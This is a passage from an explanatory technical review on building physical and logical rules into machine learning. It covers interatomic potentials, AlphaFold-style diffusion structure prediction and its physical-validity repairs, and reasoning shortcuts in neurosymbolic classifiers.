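Kreiman and colleagues found that the same kind of further training works for their plain transformer. When the model predicted forces directly, energy drifted during simulations. After further training with forces derived from the energy, the model conserved energy in 100-picosecond simulations of five molecules, although this stage of training was less stable. So a transformer with almost no built-in physics still benefited from having energy conservation enforced.

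### What current models keep

By 2026, developers had tried most combinations of the two laws. In *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026) tested 64 pretrained potentials against facts that must hold for any correct potential, so they needed no DFT results for comparison. Each of their fourteen tests turns a deviation d into a score of exp(−d/λ), where λ sets how strict the test is. A perfect potential scores 1. The table shows six of the potentials.

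| Potential | Rotation built in | Forces | Rotation score | Conservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACE-MPA-0 | Yes | From energy | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| eSEN, small | Yes | From energy | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| eSEN, small | Yes | Direct | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| PET-OAM-XL | No | From energy | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| ORB-v3 | No | From energy | 0.00 | 0.82 |
| ORB-v3 | No | Direct | 0.00 | 0.21 |

The rotation scores make the errors look larger than they are, because a deviation of 0.001 scores 0.37 and one of 0.01 scores practically zero. A potential can fail this test and still have the small average errors that Shen and colleagues measured. Rounding also lowers the scores of potentials that calculate in single precision, which may be why ORB-v3 scores below 1 on conservation even when it derives its forces from an energy.

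The conservation results are more worrying, because direct-force potentials failed all four tests, and even small violations can heat a simulation. Hänseroth and Dreßler still consider direct forces reasonable for quickly screening many materials, or when used with periodic corrections.

When developers leave a symmetry out of a network's design, the network may not learn it well. A molecule and its mirror image have the same energy, but many equivariant networks build in only rotations. Some of these networks learned the mirror symmetry almost perfectly, while others, including Meta's UMA models, learned it poorly. The error can produce a false twisting stress that slowly skews a simulated crystal. Averaging the stresses for the crystal and its mirror image fixes this but doubles the computing time.

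The strongest recent results still favour built-in structure. Liao and colleagues report that EquiformerV3, which is equivariant and can conserve energy, had the best results on three major benchmarks in April 2026. Its force errors were comparable to those of the largest UMA model, which is 23 times its size. UMA is also equivariant, so this comparison is evidence for good design more than for symmetry itself. Unconstrained networks remain attractive for their speed, but *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials* (2026) reports that they often need more passes through the training data because they must learn the symmetries and conservation laws from it.

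Building in rotational symmetry and energy conservation doesn't guarantee a correct potential. When one atom moves far away from two others, the energy that depends on all three together should fall to zero. In several of the eSEN potentials it did not, even though they have rotational symmetry built in. Hänseroth and Dreßler also trained a small MACE potential further on a single system. One training method reduced its errors against DFT but degraded its energy surface until molecular dynamics failed, even though MACE has both properties built in. The tests detected the damage, and they take about two minutes per element on an ordinary workstation.

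## Protein and drug structures: chemical rules dropped, then restored

The networks in the previous section predict forces, which a program uses to move atoms one small step at a time. Biologists and drug designers often need to know only the final shape a protein folds into and where a drug molecule settles on it. AlphaFold, a series of networks from Google DeepMind, predicts these directly. AlphaFold 2 had a good deal of chemistry built in. AlphaFold 3 left much of it out and became more accurate and more general, but some of the structures it predicts are physically impossible. Researchers have since restored some of the missing rules in similar networks without retraining them.

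### Geometry built into AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids. They all share the same backbone atoms, and each kind has its own side chain. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, built knowledge about these pieces into three parts of the system:

- The architecture treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation, and predicts the angles at which its side chain twists. This settles most of the geometry inside a piece in advance.
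- Late in training, a penalty in the loss discourages broken links between neighbouring pieces.
- After the prediction, a correction step moves the atoms downhill in a standard physical model of the forces between them, until the links have the right geometry.

The rule governing the geometry of the links is true, but the architecture does not enforce it. The network refines all parts of the chain at once, which is much easier if the chain can break temporarily. The correction step removed the remaining errors without making the structures measurably more accurate.

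AlphaFold 2 also uses evolutionary data. For each protein, it receives an alignment, which is a set of related sequences, mostly from other species. Two positions that tend to mutate together are probably close in the folded protein. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 entered CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published. Its median backbone error was 0.96 ångströms (Å), less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 Å.

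### What AlphaFold 3 left out

Treating amino acids as rigid pieces doesn't help to model a drug molecule, a strand of DNA or a metal ion. Abramson, Adler and colleagues wanted one network for all of these (*Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, 2024), and they had noticed that AlphaFold 2 lost little accuracy when they simplified the module that assembles the pieces. AlphaFold 3 therefore drops the rigid pieces, the side-chain angles and the penalty for broken links. It also drops equivariance, the built-in rotational symmetry discussed in the previous section.

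According to the review *How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* (2024), this module now lacks almost everything people had credited for AlphaFold 2's success. The rest of the network changed less. AlphaFold 3 still uses the alignment, though with much less processing, and it still works out how each pair of amino acids relates before placing any atoms.

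AlphaFold 3 places the atoms by diffusion. In training, engineers add random noise to the atom positions in a known structure, and the network learns to recover the original. Heavy noise forces it to learn the overall shape, and light noise forces it to learn details such as bond lengths. To make a prediction, a program called the sampler starts from a random cloud of atoms and repeats the update

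x_new = x + s(x̂ − x),

where x stands for the current positions, x̂ for the network's estimate of the finished structure, and s for how far the atoms move towards that estimate. The standard sampler takes 200 steps and adds fresh noise in roughly the first 150. A different random start can give a different structure, so users usually draw several samples.

The simpler design worked better. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, 2025) summarises the results for small molecules, counting a predicted pose as correct if it lies within 2 Å of the real one. Without the binding site given, AlphaFold 3 was correct about 81% of the time, compared with 38% for the best earlier method. With the binding site given, AlphaFold 3 exceeded 93%, compared with about 60% for the physics-based AutoDock Vina. On accuracy, these results fit Sutton's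 essay well.

Diffusion also introduced a new problem, as AlphaFold 3 tended to generate plausible but false structures for the parts of many proteins that are floppy and have no fixed shape. Abramson and colleagues reduced this by adding predictions from an AlphaFold 2 system to the training data, because that system predicts floppy parts as long, loose loops. AlphaFold 3 therefore learned some of the behaviour of the design it replaced from examples.

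### Structures that cannot exist

Many molecules come in left- and right-handed forms, and a protein may bind only one of them. On a benchmark of small molecules bound to proteins, Abramson and colleagues found the wrong handedness in 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions, even though its input includes a reference structure with the correct one. It also occasionally placed entire protein chains on top of each other, although atoms that are not bonded cannot occupy the same space. Ranking predictions with these errors lower made the errors rarer but did not eliminate them.

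Qurat-ul-ain, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Projection for Physically Valid Biomolecular Diffusion Models*, call a structure physically valid if it has no overlapping chains and the small molecule in it has acceptable bonds, angles, flat rings and handedness. For 26% of the 66 targets they took from CASP15, a later round of the contest, none of five AlphaFold 3 samples was valid. Two open networks of the same type, Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3, had similar trouble:

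| Benchmark | Targets with a valid structure among five: Boltz-2 | OpenFold-3 |
|---|---|---|
| CASP15 | 70% | 82% |
| CASP16 | 54% | 69% |
| PoseBusters, single proteins | 95% | 86% |
| PoseBusters, complexes | 50% | 59% |
| Boltz test set | 61% | 68% |

Most of the errors were overlaps between chains. On the Boltz test set, the best structures from Boltz-2 contained 576 pairs of clashing chains but only 86 errors inside small molecules. The network had learned bond lengths and angles from data well enough that building them in would now add little, but it had learned much less well that two chains cannot occupy the same space.

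### Steering by physical potentials

Wohlwend, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Boltz-1 Democratizing Biomolecular Interaction Modeling*, restored the rules during sampling. Boltz-1 is an open counterpart to AlphaFold 3. Their method, steering, adds up seven penalties into an energy E(x), which is zero when a structure x obeys every rule and rises as the violations get worse. Steering aims to generate structures with a probability proportional to

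p(x)·exp(−λE(x)),

where p(x) is the probability that the network would generate x by itself and λ sets the weight of the rules. The sampler works on several candidates at once. It nudges each one in the direction that lowers E, and from time to time it drops candidates with a high energy and copies those with a low one.

Steering is meant to make structures valid, and in tests by Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues, steered Boltz-2 produced a valid structure for every target it could finish. But it took 1.5 to 2.1 times as long as the ordinary version, and it ran out of memory on nine targets using a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes.

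Steering can also make a prediction worse. In one example, the best of five ordinary samples placed a small molecule within 0.31 Å of its true position, while the best steered sample was 3.71 Å away. In another, the error grew from 1.37 Å to 11.16 Å. In both cases the steered samples agreed closely with each other, so a chemist who took agreement as a sign of reliability would have trusted a clean but wrong answer. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues chose these two cases to illustrate the problem. Across the benchmarks, steered and ordinary Boltz-2 differed in accuracy only within the noise.

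### Projection: a small correction, repeated forty times

Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues propose a cheaper repair. It takes advantage of the fact that a program can test these rules on any structure, at any step, without knowing the true one. In each of the last 40 steps, their method corrects the network's estimate x̂ before the sampler uses it:

1. It looks for atoms in different chains that are closer together than 85% of the sum of their radii. The shortfall is their overlap.
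2. It takes the 200 worst pairs and pushes each pair apart by a quarter of its overlap, without moving any atom more than 0.45 Å.
3. In small molecules, it brings bond lengths and angles back into their normal ranges, flattens rings that should be flat, and turns parts with the wrong handedness the right way round.
4. The sampler then moves the atoms towards the corrected estimate.

Two carbon atoms with radii of 1.7 Å, for example, should be at least 0.85 × 3.4 = 2.89 Å apart. If they are 2.09 Å apart, the overlap is 0.8 Å and each atom moves 0.1 Å. The calculation does not require running the network again, so it adds almost no time and uses no measurable extra memory.

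After a correction removed overlap, the network's next estimate restored 92% of it on average. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues measured this in 20 Boltz-2 samples for the four CASP16 targets that needed the most repair.

The remaining 8% was enough to reduce the overlap in the network's own estimates, measured before each correction, by 80% over the 40 steps. By the end, the network was proposing structures that needed little correction. An 80% drop requires an average reduction of only 4% per step, because 0.96⁴⁰ is about 0.2. In control runs with the same random starts and no corrections, the overlap rose by 12%.

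The next table shows that timing matters a lot. It covers 134 difficult targets, each of which had at least one invalid sample from Boltz-2. The accuracy score compares the distances between atoms with those in the experimental structure, and a perfect score is 1.

| When the correction acts | Valid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Only in the noisy phase | 2% | 0.81 |
| In the last 40 steps | 100% | 0.81 |
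| Once, after sampling | 22% | 0.81 |
| Repeatedly, after sampling | 90% | 0.79 |

In the noisy phase, each step shifts atoms by random amounts several times larger than the biggest permitted correction, so the noise erases corrections before they can add up. Corrections made after sampling persist, but the network can no longer adjust the rest of the structure to fit them. Conventional energy minimisation after sampling had the same drawback. On 42 CASP16 targets, it raised validity from 60% to 88% but lowered accuracy, mostly for the structures that were best beforehand.

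With projection in the last 40 steps, both Boltz-2 and OpenFold-3 reached 100% validity on all five benchmarks, and their accuracy hardly changed. A target counted as valid if at least one of its five samples was valid, so individual samples could still fail. The method doesn't guarantee validity, because each correction is partial. To leave a margin, it aims for a distance between atoms of 85% of their summed radii, while the benchmark counts a clash only below 75%.

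The benchmark also tests the same rules that the projection enforces, so a perfect score is less impressive than it sounds. It does not cover the protein's backbone, the placement of hydrogen atoms or strained twists in a small molecule. Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues therefore ran separate checks on bond geometry, packing and energy. The results were nearly the same with and without projection, except that the worst bond in a typical protein was off by 0.11 Å instead of 0.07 Å.

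### Binding sites that can no longer bind

A valid structure may still show a drug in a place where it would never bind. Masters and colleagues tested for this by destroying binding sites. They began with CDK2, an enzyme that binds ATP, the molecule that supplies cells with energy. ATP is negatively charged, and positively charged amino acids help hold it in place. The researchers changed the 11 amino acids whose side chains touch it in three ways:

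- Removal turns them all into glycine, which has almost no side chain.
- Packing turns them all into phenylalanine, whose bulky, oily rings should fill the pocket.
- Inversion replaces each with one of very different size and polarity, such as a large one for a small one.

AlphaFold 3, Boltz-1 and two similar networks all kept ATP in the same pose in the enzyme CDK2 after the binding site was removed. When the pocket was filled, two of the four still placed ATP entirely inside it, and several predictions had overlapping atoms. The networks could have memorised this structure, because CDK2 with ATP was in their training data. But three of the four also barely moved a drug-like molecule bound to another enzyme, MEK1, and none had trained on the structure of that pair.

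Masters and colleagues then repeated the three changes on 285 complexes, using only AlphaFold 3. After each change, the model kept the old pose in more than half of the cases it had originally got right. A high confidence score did little to rule out this error. Among complexes scoring above 80 out of 100, 78% of the original predictions were within 2 Å of the real pose, and 42–52% were still within 2 Å of it after the changes.

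To find out whether ATP should still bind, the researchers ran physics simulations of the altered CDK2. The probability of finding ATP bound was 0.61 in the natural protein, 0.42 after removal, and zero after packing or inversion. Leaving ATP in place is therefore a clear mistake after packing or inversion, but not clearly one after removal, because ATP can still bind to the backbone. The simulations covered only a few systems, so a few of the other altered sites may still bind, but probably not more than half.

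The networks did respond to some changes. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a sugar, which weakens its binding, AlphaFold 3 gradually moved the sugar out of the protein's pocket, and Chai-1 did so at once. When they replaced ATP's negatively charged tail with a positively charged one, AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 eventually shifted part of the molecule, but the rest stayed bound. In the simulations, none of these versions stayed bound.

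### Forty per cent of a protein replaced

In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) extended the test from the binding site to the whole protein. They took 200 proteins published after AlphaFold 3's training data ended and replaced up to 70% of the amino acids with ones likely to ruin the fold. They compared each new prediction with the original one using the TM-score, on which 1 means identical and anything above 0.5 usually means the same overall fold.

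On average, AlphaFold 3 still predicted the same fold for single-chain proteins when 40% of the sequence was replaced. Contacts between chains were more sensitive, and about half had changed when 20% was replaced. At that level the average confidence score was 0.62, just above the usual threshold of 0.6 for a reliable prediction. The researchers also took 15 proteins known to switch between folds and mutated the regions responsible. AlphaFold 3 mostly kept the original fold for these too.

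Nobody made the mutated proteins in a laboratory, so the study can measure how little the predictions change but not how wrong they are. A few lightly mutated proteins may well keep their shape, but it would be surprising if most of the heavily mutated ones did.

The alignment is a likely reason. A search for relatives of a mutated protein tends to return the same sequences as before, so much of the network's input stays the same. In *AlphaInterp* (Feldman and Skolnick, 2026), removing the alignment lowered AlphaFold 3's average TM-score against experimental structures from 0.94 to 0.54, even for unmutated proteins. A few distant relatives were enough to restore the fold. In tests by Feldman and colleagues, ESMFold, which uses no alignment, changed its predictions after far fewer mutations, though it is less accurate on normal proteins. If this explanation is right, the evolutionary evidence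 that makes AlphaFold 3 accurate on natural proteins also makes it slow to change its predictions when those proteins are mutated.

Other evidence suggests that these networks can capture the effects of realistic mutations. *Benchmarking Boltz-2 for relative kinase-inhibitor interaction patterns across conformational states* (2026) tested Boltz-2's predictions of how strongly drugs bind to a group of enzymes, including versions with mutations that make them resistant. The predictions had a correlation of about 0.81 with the measurements, compared with 0.53 for the best simple baseline. However, the test covered binding strength rather than pose, and resistance mutations change far less than a whole binding site. *Reliability of AI Methods in Drug Discovery* (2026) found weaker results on two large sets of compounds, where Boltz-2 did not consistently predict a single binding site and its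 estimates of binding strength agreed only weakly to moderately with physics-based calculations.

### Valid is not the same as correct

A program can check bond lengths and detect clashes using only a structure's coordinates and a table of normal values. But measuring how far a predicted pose is from the real one requires knowing the real pose, which is unknown when a prediction is needed. A structure can therefore pass every check and still be wrong. For example, Abramson and colleagues report that the protein cereblon is open when nothing is bound to it and closes around a drug. AlphaFold 3 predicts the closed form in both cases, and checking bond lengths and clashes would not reveal the mistake.

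The same limit applies to choosing among samples. A checker can identify the valid ones, but users rely on the network's confidence score to find the most accurate. Feldman and colleagues found that AlphaFold 3's highest-scoring sample was the most accurate of five only about 25% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. When it wasn't the most accurate, it was usually close, because the samples were similar, but sometimes it was much less accurate.

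In *AtomSteer*, Cai, Jäger and colleagues (2026) describe a newer method that also corrects Boltz-2's estimates during sampling. When a molecule's arrangement around a double bond is wrong, the method rotates a whole branch of the molecule, because moving single atoms would distort the bonds. A prediction counts as a success only if it is valid, has the right three-dimensional chemistry and puts the molecule in the right place. The method raised the success rate from 36.5% with Boltz's steering to 45.2%, so more than half of the predictions still failed at least one of these tests.

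It is unclear whether anyone has run the mutation challenge on a steered or projected network. Masters and colleagues ran Boltz-1 with its default settings, and Qurat-ul-ain and colleagues did not include the challenge in their tests. Steering or projection would probably bring only a modest improvement. Replacing the binding site's residues with glycine empties the pocket, so the old pose causes no clash and the rules have nothing to correct. Filling the pocket with phenylalanine does cause clashes, but projection removes them with the smallest possible movements, which may just squeeze the molecule in among the rings. Projection also enforces no rule about the attraction or repulsion between charges.

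Masters and colleagues recommend running a physical simulation or an experiment before relying on a predicted pose. A simulation can test whether a molecule would stay where the network puts it, but it takes far longer than the prediction and is also approximate. For example, ATP was unbound 39% of the time in their simulation of the natural CDK2.

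## Neurosymbolic classifiers: obeying the rules with the wrong concepts

A program can check a predicted structure against a chemical rule because both describe the positions of atoms. Many other rules concern things that the input does not list. A traffic rule may refer to pedestrians, for example, but a dashcam records only pixels. Neurosymbolic classifiers therefore use a network that learns to recognise the things in the rule. Their decisions can follow the rule perfectly even when the network has learned to recognise something else.

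### From pixels to symbols to a decision

A neurosymbolic classifier works in two stages. A network turns the input into symbols, which are outputs with names such as "pedestrian" or "red light", and fixed logic turns the symbols into a decision. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use a simplified driving task as their main example. Its rule is

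stop if and only if there is a pedestrian or a red light.

In the probabilistic version of the design, the network gives each symbol a probability. The probability of a decision is the total probability of the symbol states that lead to it. Suppose the network gives "red light" a probability of 0.9 and "pedestrian" 0.2, and treats the two as independent. The car may go only if neither symbol is on, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92.

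Engineers usually train the network on images labelled only with the correct decision, because labelling every pedestrian and traffic light costs much more. The network has to learn on its own when each symbol should be on.

This design makes the rule a hard constraint, so a decision that contradicts the symbols has a probability of zero, even on images unlike any in the training data. Other neurosymbolic designs give weaker guarantees. Semantic loss makes the rule a soft constraint, so a new image may still lead to a forbidden decision. An older approach sets the network's weights by hand to carry out the logic, but that knowledge may disappear as training continues, according to *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics* (d'Avila Garcez and Odense, 2025).

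In all of these designs, engineers name the symbol "pedestrian", but the network learns from the data when to turn it on, so none of them guarantees that the symbol responds to pedestrians.

### Twenty-seven ways to obey one rule

A reasoning shortcut occurs when a classifier makes correct decisions that follow the rule, but bases them on symbols that don't mean what their names suggest. We can count the shortcuts for the driving rule. The true situation can be an empty road, a pedestrian, a red light, or both a pedestrian and a red light. A network could assign any of four symbol states to each of these four situations, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible assignments, which we call readings.

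The car should go only when the road is empty, and only one symbol state leads to "go", so the network has to read the empty road correctly. In each of the other three situations the car should stop, and any of three symbol states leads to "stop". That leaves 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings that always give the right decision. One is the intended reading and the other 26 are shortcuts. In one shortcut, the "red light" symbol turns on for both pedestrians and red lights. In another, the two symbols have swapped meanings.

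If the car must also stop for stop signs, seven of the eight symbol states lead to "stop", and the number of readings that always give the right decision grows to 7⁷ = 823,543.

All 27 readings are correct on every possible image, so more data cannot rule these shortcuts out and test accuracy cannot reveal them. The rule is also correct and complete for this task, so the shortcuts do not come from errors in it.

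*Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic analysis of shortcuts. It concludes that they are hard to deal with and that they cast doubt on how far people can trust or interpret existing neurosymbolic systems. On BDD-OIA, a benchmark of real dashcam images, classifiers can predict driving actions accurately and obey the traffic rules while confusing pedestrians with red lights. Researchers have found shortcuts on many benchmarks, but nobody knows how common they are in practical use.

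### The ambulance

A shortcut does no harm if people care only about the decisions and never change the rule. But researchers say one advantage of neurosymbolic systems is that engineers can keep the trained network and give it new rules. Marconato and colleagues imagine doing this for an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. In an emergency, its decision depends only on the "pedestrian" symbol.

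The 27 readings were equally good under the old rule, but they now behave very differently:

| Behaviour in an emergency | Number of readings |
|---|---|
| Always correct | 4 |
| Stops for every pedestrian, but also for red lights on an otherwise clear road | 8 |
| Drives on in at least one situation with a pedestrian in the road | 15 |

More than half of the readings that were perfect in ordinary traffic would endanger someone under the new rule, even though the logic would still work as written.

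Shortcuts also undermine oversight. When a car stops for a pedestrian, the system's explanation may list a red light as the reason, even though there is no traffic light in the image. Shortcuts also weaken formal verification, in which software proves that a system meets a written specification. An engineer could validly prove that the car always stops when the "pedestrian" symbol is on, but the proof would not protect a pedestrian if the network turned on a different symbol.

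### Adding handwritten digits

Researchers often study shortcuts with pictures of handwritten digits, where the correct symbols are easy to check. The network reads two digits, the fixed logic adds them, and the training data give only the sum.

Suppose the data contain just two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. The network can read the first two digits in ten ways that add up to 9 and the other two in six ways that add up to 5, so 60 readings fit the data. Marconato and colleagues describe one in which the network reads 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6. It gets both training sums right but all eight other sums of these four digits wrong. Two more training examples, 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8, would leave only the intended reading.

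Addition leaves no shortcuts if the network reads each digit separately and the data cover every pair. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved in 2023 that reducing errors in the final answer also reduces errors in the symbols, provided the network reads each input separately and the rule gives a different answer for each pair of identical inputs. Addition meets this condition because 0 + 0, 1 + 1 and 2 + 2 all have different sums. The condition fails for a rule that only checks whether two binary digits differ, and a network using that rule can swap 0 and 1 and still get every final answer right.

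Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, tested whether training finds the intended reading when no other reading fits the examples. They began with four sums: 0 + 0, 0 + 1, 2 + 3 and 2 + 4. Three readings fit these if the network uses only the names 0 to 4. Adding 0 + 2 = 2 leaves only the intended one. The table shows how many digits each system then named correctly.

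| System | Four sums | With 0 + 2 | With 0 + 2, 0 + 3 and 0 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 21% | 26% | 30% |
| Semantic loss | 19% | 19% | 27% |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| NeurASP | 41% | 97% | 99% |
| MatLP, Takemura and Inoue's method | 41% | 68% | 99.5% |

Removing the ambiguity was enough for NeurASP and eventually for MatLP, but the others hardly improved. A system would score about 19% by giving every image the same name. The systems that still failed with the extra sums got stuck in training, much as some of the physics-informed networks did. Their failures are not shortcuts in the strict sense, because no wrong reading fits the data any more. The comparison may be unfair to some systems, since DeepProbLog's score is far below the 20% expected from guessing and every system trained for only five passes through the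 data.

### Satisfying a rule by avoiding it

In another experiment, Takemura and Inoue directly compared obedience to a rule with knowledge of the concept. They removed every label for the digit 6 from the training data and instead supplied the rule that an image is a 6 if it looks like a 9 when turned upside down. A network can satisfy this rule by learning to recognise 6s, or by never classifying an upside-down image as a 9, in which case the rule never applies.

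| System | Accuracy on all digits | Upside-down 6s not read as 9 | 6s recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 88% | 33% | 0% |
| Semantic loss | 76% | 100% | 0% |
| NeurASP | 88% | 99% | 0% |
| DeepProbLog | 87% | 94% | 0% |
| DeepStochLog | 97% | 35% | 98% |
| MatLP | 97% | 78% | 92% |

The network trained with semantic loss satisfied the rule on every test image of a 6 but recognised none of them as a 6. It also did worse overall than a network trained without the rule. DeepStochLog and MatLP learned to recognise 6s, but on a second collection of handwriting they recognised only 57% and 42% of them, respectively.

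Takemura and Inoue attribute MatLP's success partly to tying each network output to a single logical statement, so that the network must give a definite answer. But NeurASP also does this and failed this test, while DeepStochLog succeeded here but failed on the sums. Only the new method did well in both experiments. The experiments cover only digits, and Takemura and Inoue say their findings still need testing on more complex tasks.

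### Concept labels and separate objects

The most direct remedy is to label some images with the concepts they contain. In the driving example, labelled images of a pedestrian alone would reduce the 27 readings to 9, and labels for all three "stop" situations would leave only the intended one. In the worst case, people have to label every combination of concepts, because a flexible network can fit the labelled combinations and still misread the rest. BDD-OIA has 21 concepts, which would give about two million combinations if each were either present or absent.

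Marconato and colleagues report that concept labels eliminated shortcuts on three families of synthetic benchmarks but not on BDD-OIA. Engineers could get the labels from a large pretrained model, but its mistakes would then enter the training data.

Processing each object separately needs no extra labels. If one network receives only the part of the image where a pedestrian might be, and another receives only the traffic light, each symbol can depend only on its own object. Of the 27 readings, only the intended one remains possible. But in a real street scene, someone has to draw boxes around the objects or rely on an object detector, which makes errors of its own.

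Some easier remedies need neither labels nor boxes. For example, engineers can require a second network to redraw the input from the symbols. This prevents the first network from giving a 3 and a 5 the same name, since the second could not then redraw both correctly. The first network can still swap the two names, because the symbols would carry the same information. Marconato and Teso (2023), in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, had already pointed out the limits of both redrawing and concept labels. If the network has only shuffled the names, people can rename the symbols afterwards with a few labelled examples, but renaming cannot separate two concepts that the network has merged.

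### Several tasks at once

Another approach is to train the network on several tasks that use the same symbols. Training on both the ordinary traffic rule and the ambulance rule would reduce the 27 readings to the 4 that are correct under both. The "pedestrian" symbol is right in all four, but the "red light" symbol may still be wrong when there is a pedestrian in the road, since neither rule depends on the light in that case.

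The choice of tasks matters. With the two sums 4 + 5 and 3 + 2, extra tasks narrow the readings as follows:

| What the system must predict | Readings that fit |
|---|---|
| The sum | 60 |
| The sum, and whether the first digit is larger | 15 |
| The sum and the product | 4 |
| All three | 1 |

The sum and the product together still allow three shortcuts, because swapping 4 with 5, 3 with 2, or both changes neither result. Adding the comparison removes these shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues state that the sum and the product alone leave only the intended reading. Even specialists can overlook a shortcut in an example with four digits, which is a good reason to have a computer search for them. Extra tasks also require extra labels, and there is no general method for designing a set of tasks that removes every shortcut.

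### Prototypes

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, reduced the number of labels needed by changing how the network recognises a concept. Their network turns each image into a point in an abstract space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype, and the probability that a new image shows concept c is proportional to

exp(−d_c²),

where d_c is the distance from the image's point to the prototype of c. If d² is 1 for the digit 4 and 3 for the digit 9, and all other prototypes are far away, the network gives 4 a probability of 0.88.

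In an ordinary network, a few labelled images have little influence on how the network classifies the many unlabelled ones, where only the rule guides training. With prototypes, every training update also depends on how close the image is to each labelled example. It is therefore hard to train the network to classify an image that looks like the labelled 4 as a 9, even if that would satisfy the rule.

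Andolfi and Giunchiglia added prototypes to DeepProbLog and gave it only one labelled example of each concept. Its F1 score, which falls when a system misses a concept or reports one that is absent, rose from 4% to 96% on a digit task and from 25% to 94% on a task with geometric shapes.

The method depends on images of the same concept forming a distinct cluster, which is easier for digits than for pedestrians in traffic. Prototypes also improved the concepts on BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues say that neither prototypes nor ordinary concept labels remove every shortcut there.

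### Searching for shortcuts before training

Whether a task allows shortcuts depends on its rules and on the combinations of concepts in its data, so engineers can check for them before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, April 2026) automates the check by giving a logic solver the rules and the intended meaning of each network output. The solver looks for any other assignment of meanings that satisfies the rules. If it finds none, only the intended meanings satisfy the rules, assuming that each output stands for a different concept.

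With that assumption, the solver found only one shortcut on a task with even and odd digits, compared with 35 without it. The assumption removed all the shortcuts on two of the eight tasks tested. On both driving tasks, however, the solver reached its limit of 10,000 shortcuts with or without it. Each search took about half a second or less.

The driving figures may exaggerate the problem. Takemura and colleagues represented each of the more complex tasks with only two to eight made-up examples, and a full training set would probably rule out many of the 10,000 shortcuts. A result of zero shortcuts is more informative, because adding data cannot create new ones.

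The same program can repair a task by fixing the meaning of one output at a time until no shortcuts remain. Digit tasks needed one or two such fixes. BDD-OIA needed 21, one for every output, which amounts to specifying every concept by hand. The repair failed on the other driving task, which is odd because fixing all 21 outputs should leave only the intended meanings.

Takemura and colleagues also prove that the check is coNP-complete, which means no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. They show that a simpler check, which tests only swaps of two values, can miss a shortcut. Suppose three outputs must take the values 0, 1 and 2, each one more than the last, with 0 following 2. Swapping any two values breaks this rule, but replacing every value with the next one does not.

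### Uncertainty about concepts

If some shortcuts remain, the system can at least report which symbols are unreliable. Ordinary neurosymbolic classifiers usually assign very high confidence to their symbols, including the wrong ones. BEARS, a 2024 method described by Marconato and colleagues, trains five to ten networks on the same task and rewards them for interpreting the inputs differently. One network may label pedestrians as red lights while another labels red lights as pedestrians. Averaging their predictions gives low confidence for those two symbols, where the networks disagree, and high confidence for green lights, where they agree.

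This shows people which explanations to distrust and which concepts to label first, but it does not remove any shortcuts. In tests, using it to choose which concepts to label improved the symbols with fewer labels than standard methods needed.

A single network often cannot express this kind of uncertainty, because most designs treat the symbols as independent. Suppose a pedestrian is in the road and the network is uncertain whether to turn on "pedestrian" or "red light". Either one alone would stop the car. If the network gives each a probability of 0.5 and the logic treats them as independent, the probability that both are off is 0.25. The probability of "stop" is then only 0.75, although both readings lead to "stop". Training avoids this loss of accuracy by making the network confident in one reading, which may be wrong. A newer method, NeSyDM, fills in the symbols one after another, so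 that each can depend on the others. It matches or improves on BEARS and trains only one network.

### Would larger pretrained networks solve the problem?

Making the network larger should not help by itself. All 27 readings fit the driving data perfectly, and a larger network can learn at least as many of them as a small one. One remedy is to restrict what the network can learn, and enlarging it does the opposite.

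Pretraining is more promising. A model trained on a huge number of images and captions has probably already learned to distinguish pedestrians from traffic lights, because people describe them in different words. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to act partly like concept labels and partly like training on many tasks. If so, general learning at scale would give the names in the rule roughly the right meanings, which the built-in rule could not do.

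The evidence so far is indirect. Marconato and colleagues cite studies from 2025 in which models trained on images and text failed to identify some basic visual concepts, though newer models may do better. They also cite Stein and colleagues, who asked language models to solve tasks by naming concepts and writing a program that uses them. The models sometimes reached high accuracy with symbols that did not match the input. This resembles a reasoning shortcut, but the existing theory does not cover it because the model writes the rules as well as the symbols. A system that learns its own rules, as many of the concept bottleneck models in the next section do, can have far more shortcuts than one with fixed rules.

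Marconato and colleagues still treated the effect of pretraining as an open question in August 2026. A direct test would train the same classifier on driving decisions alone, starting from pretrained networks of increasing size, and measure how often its "pedestrian" concept corresponds to an actual pedestrian.

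## Concept bottlenecks: forcing a model to decide through human concepts

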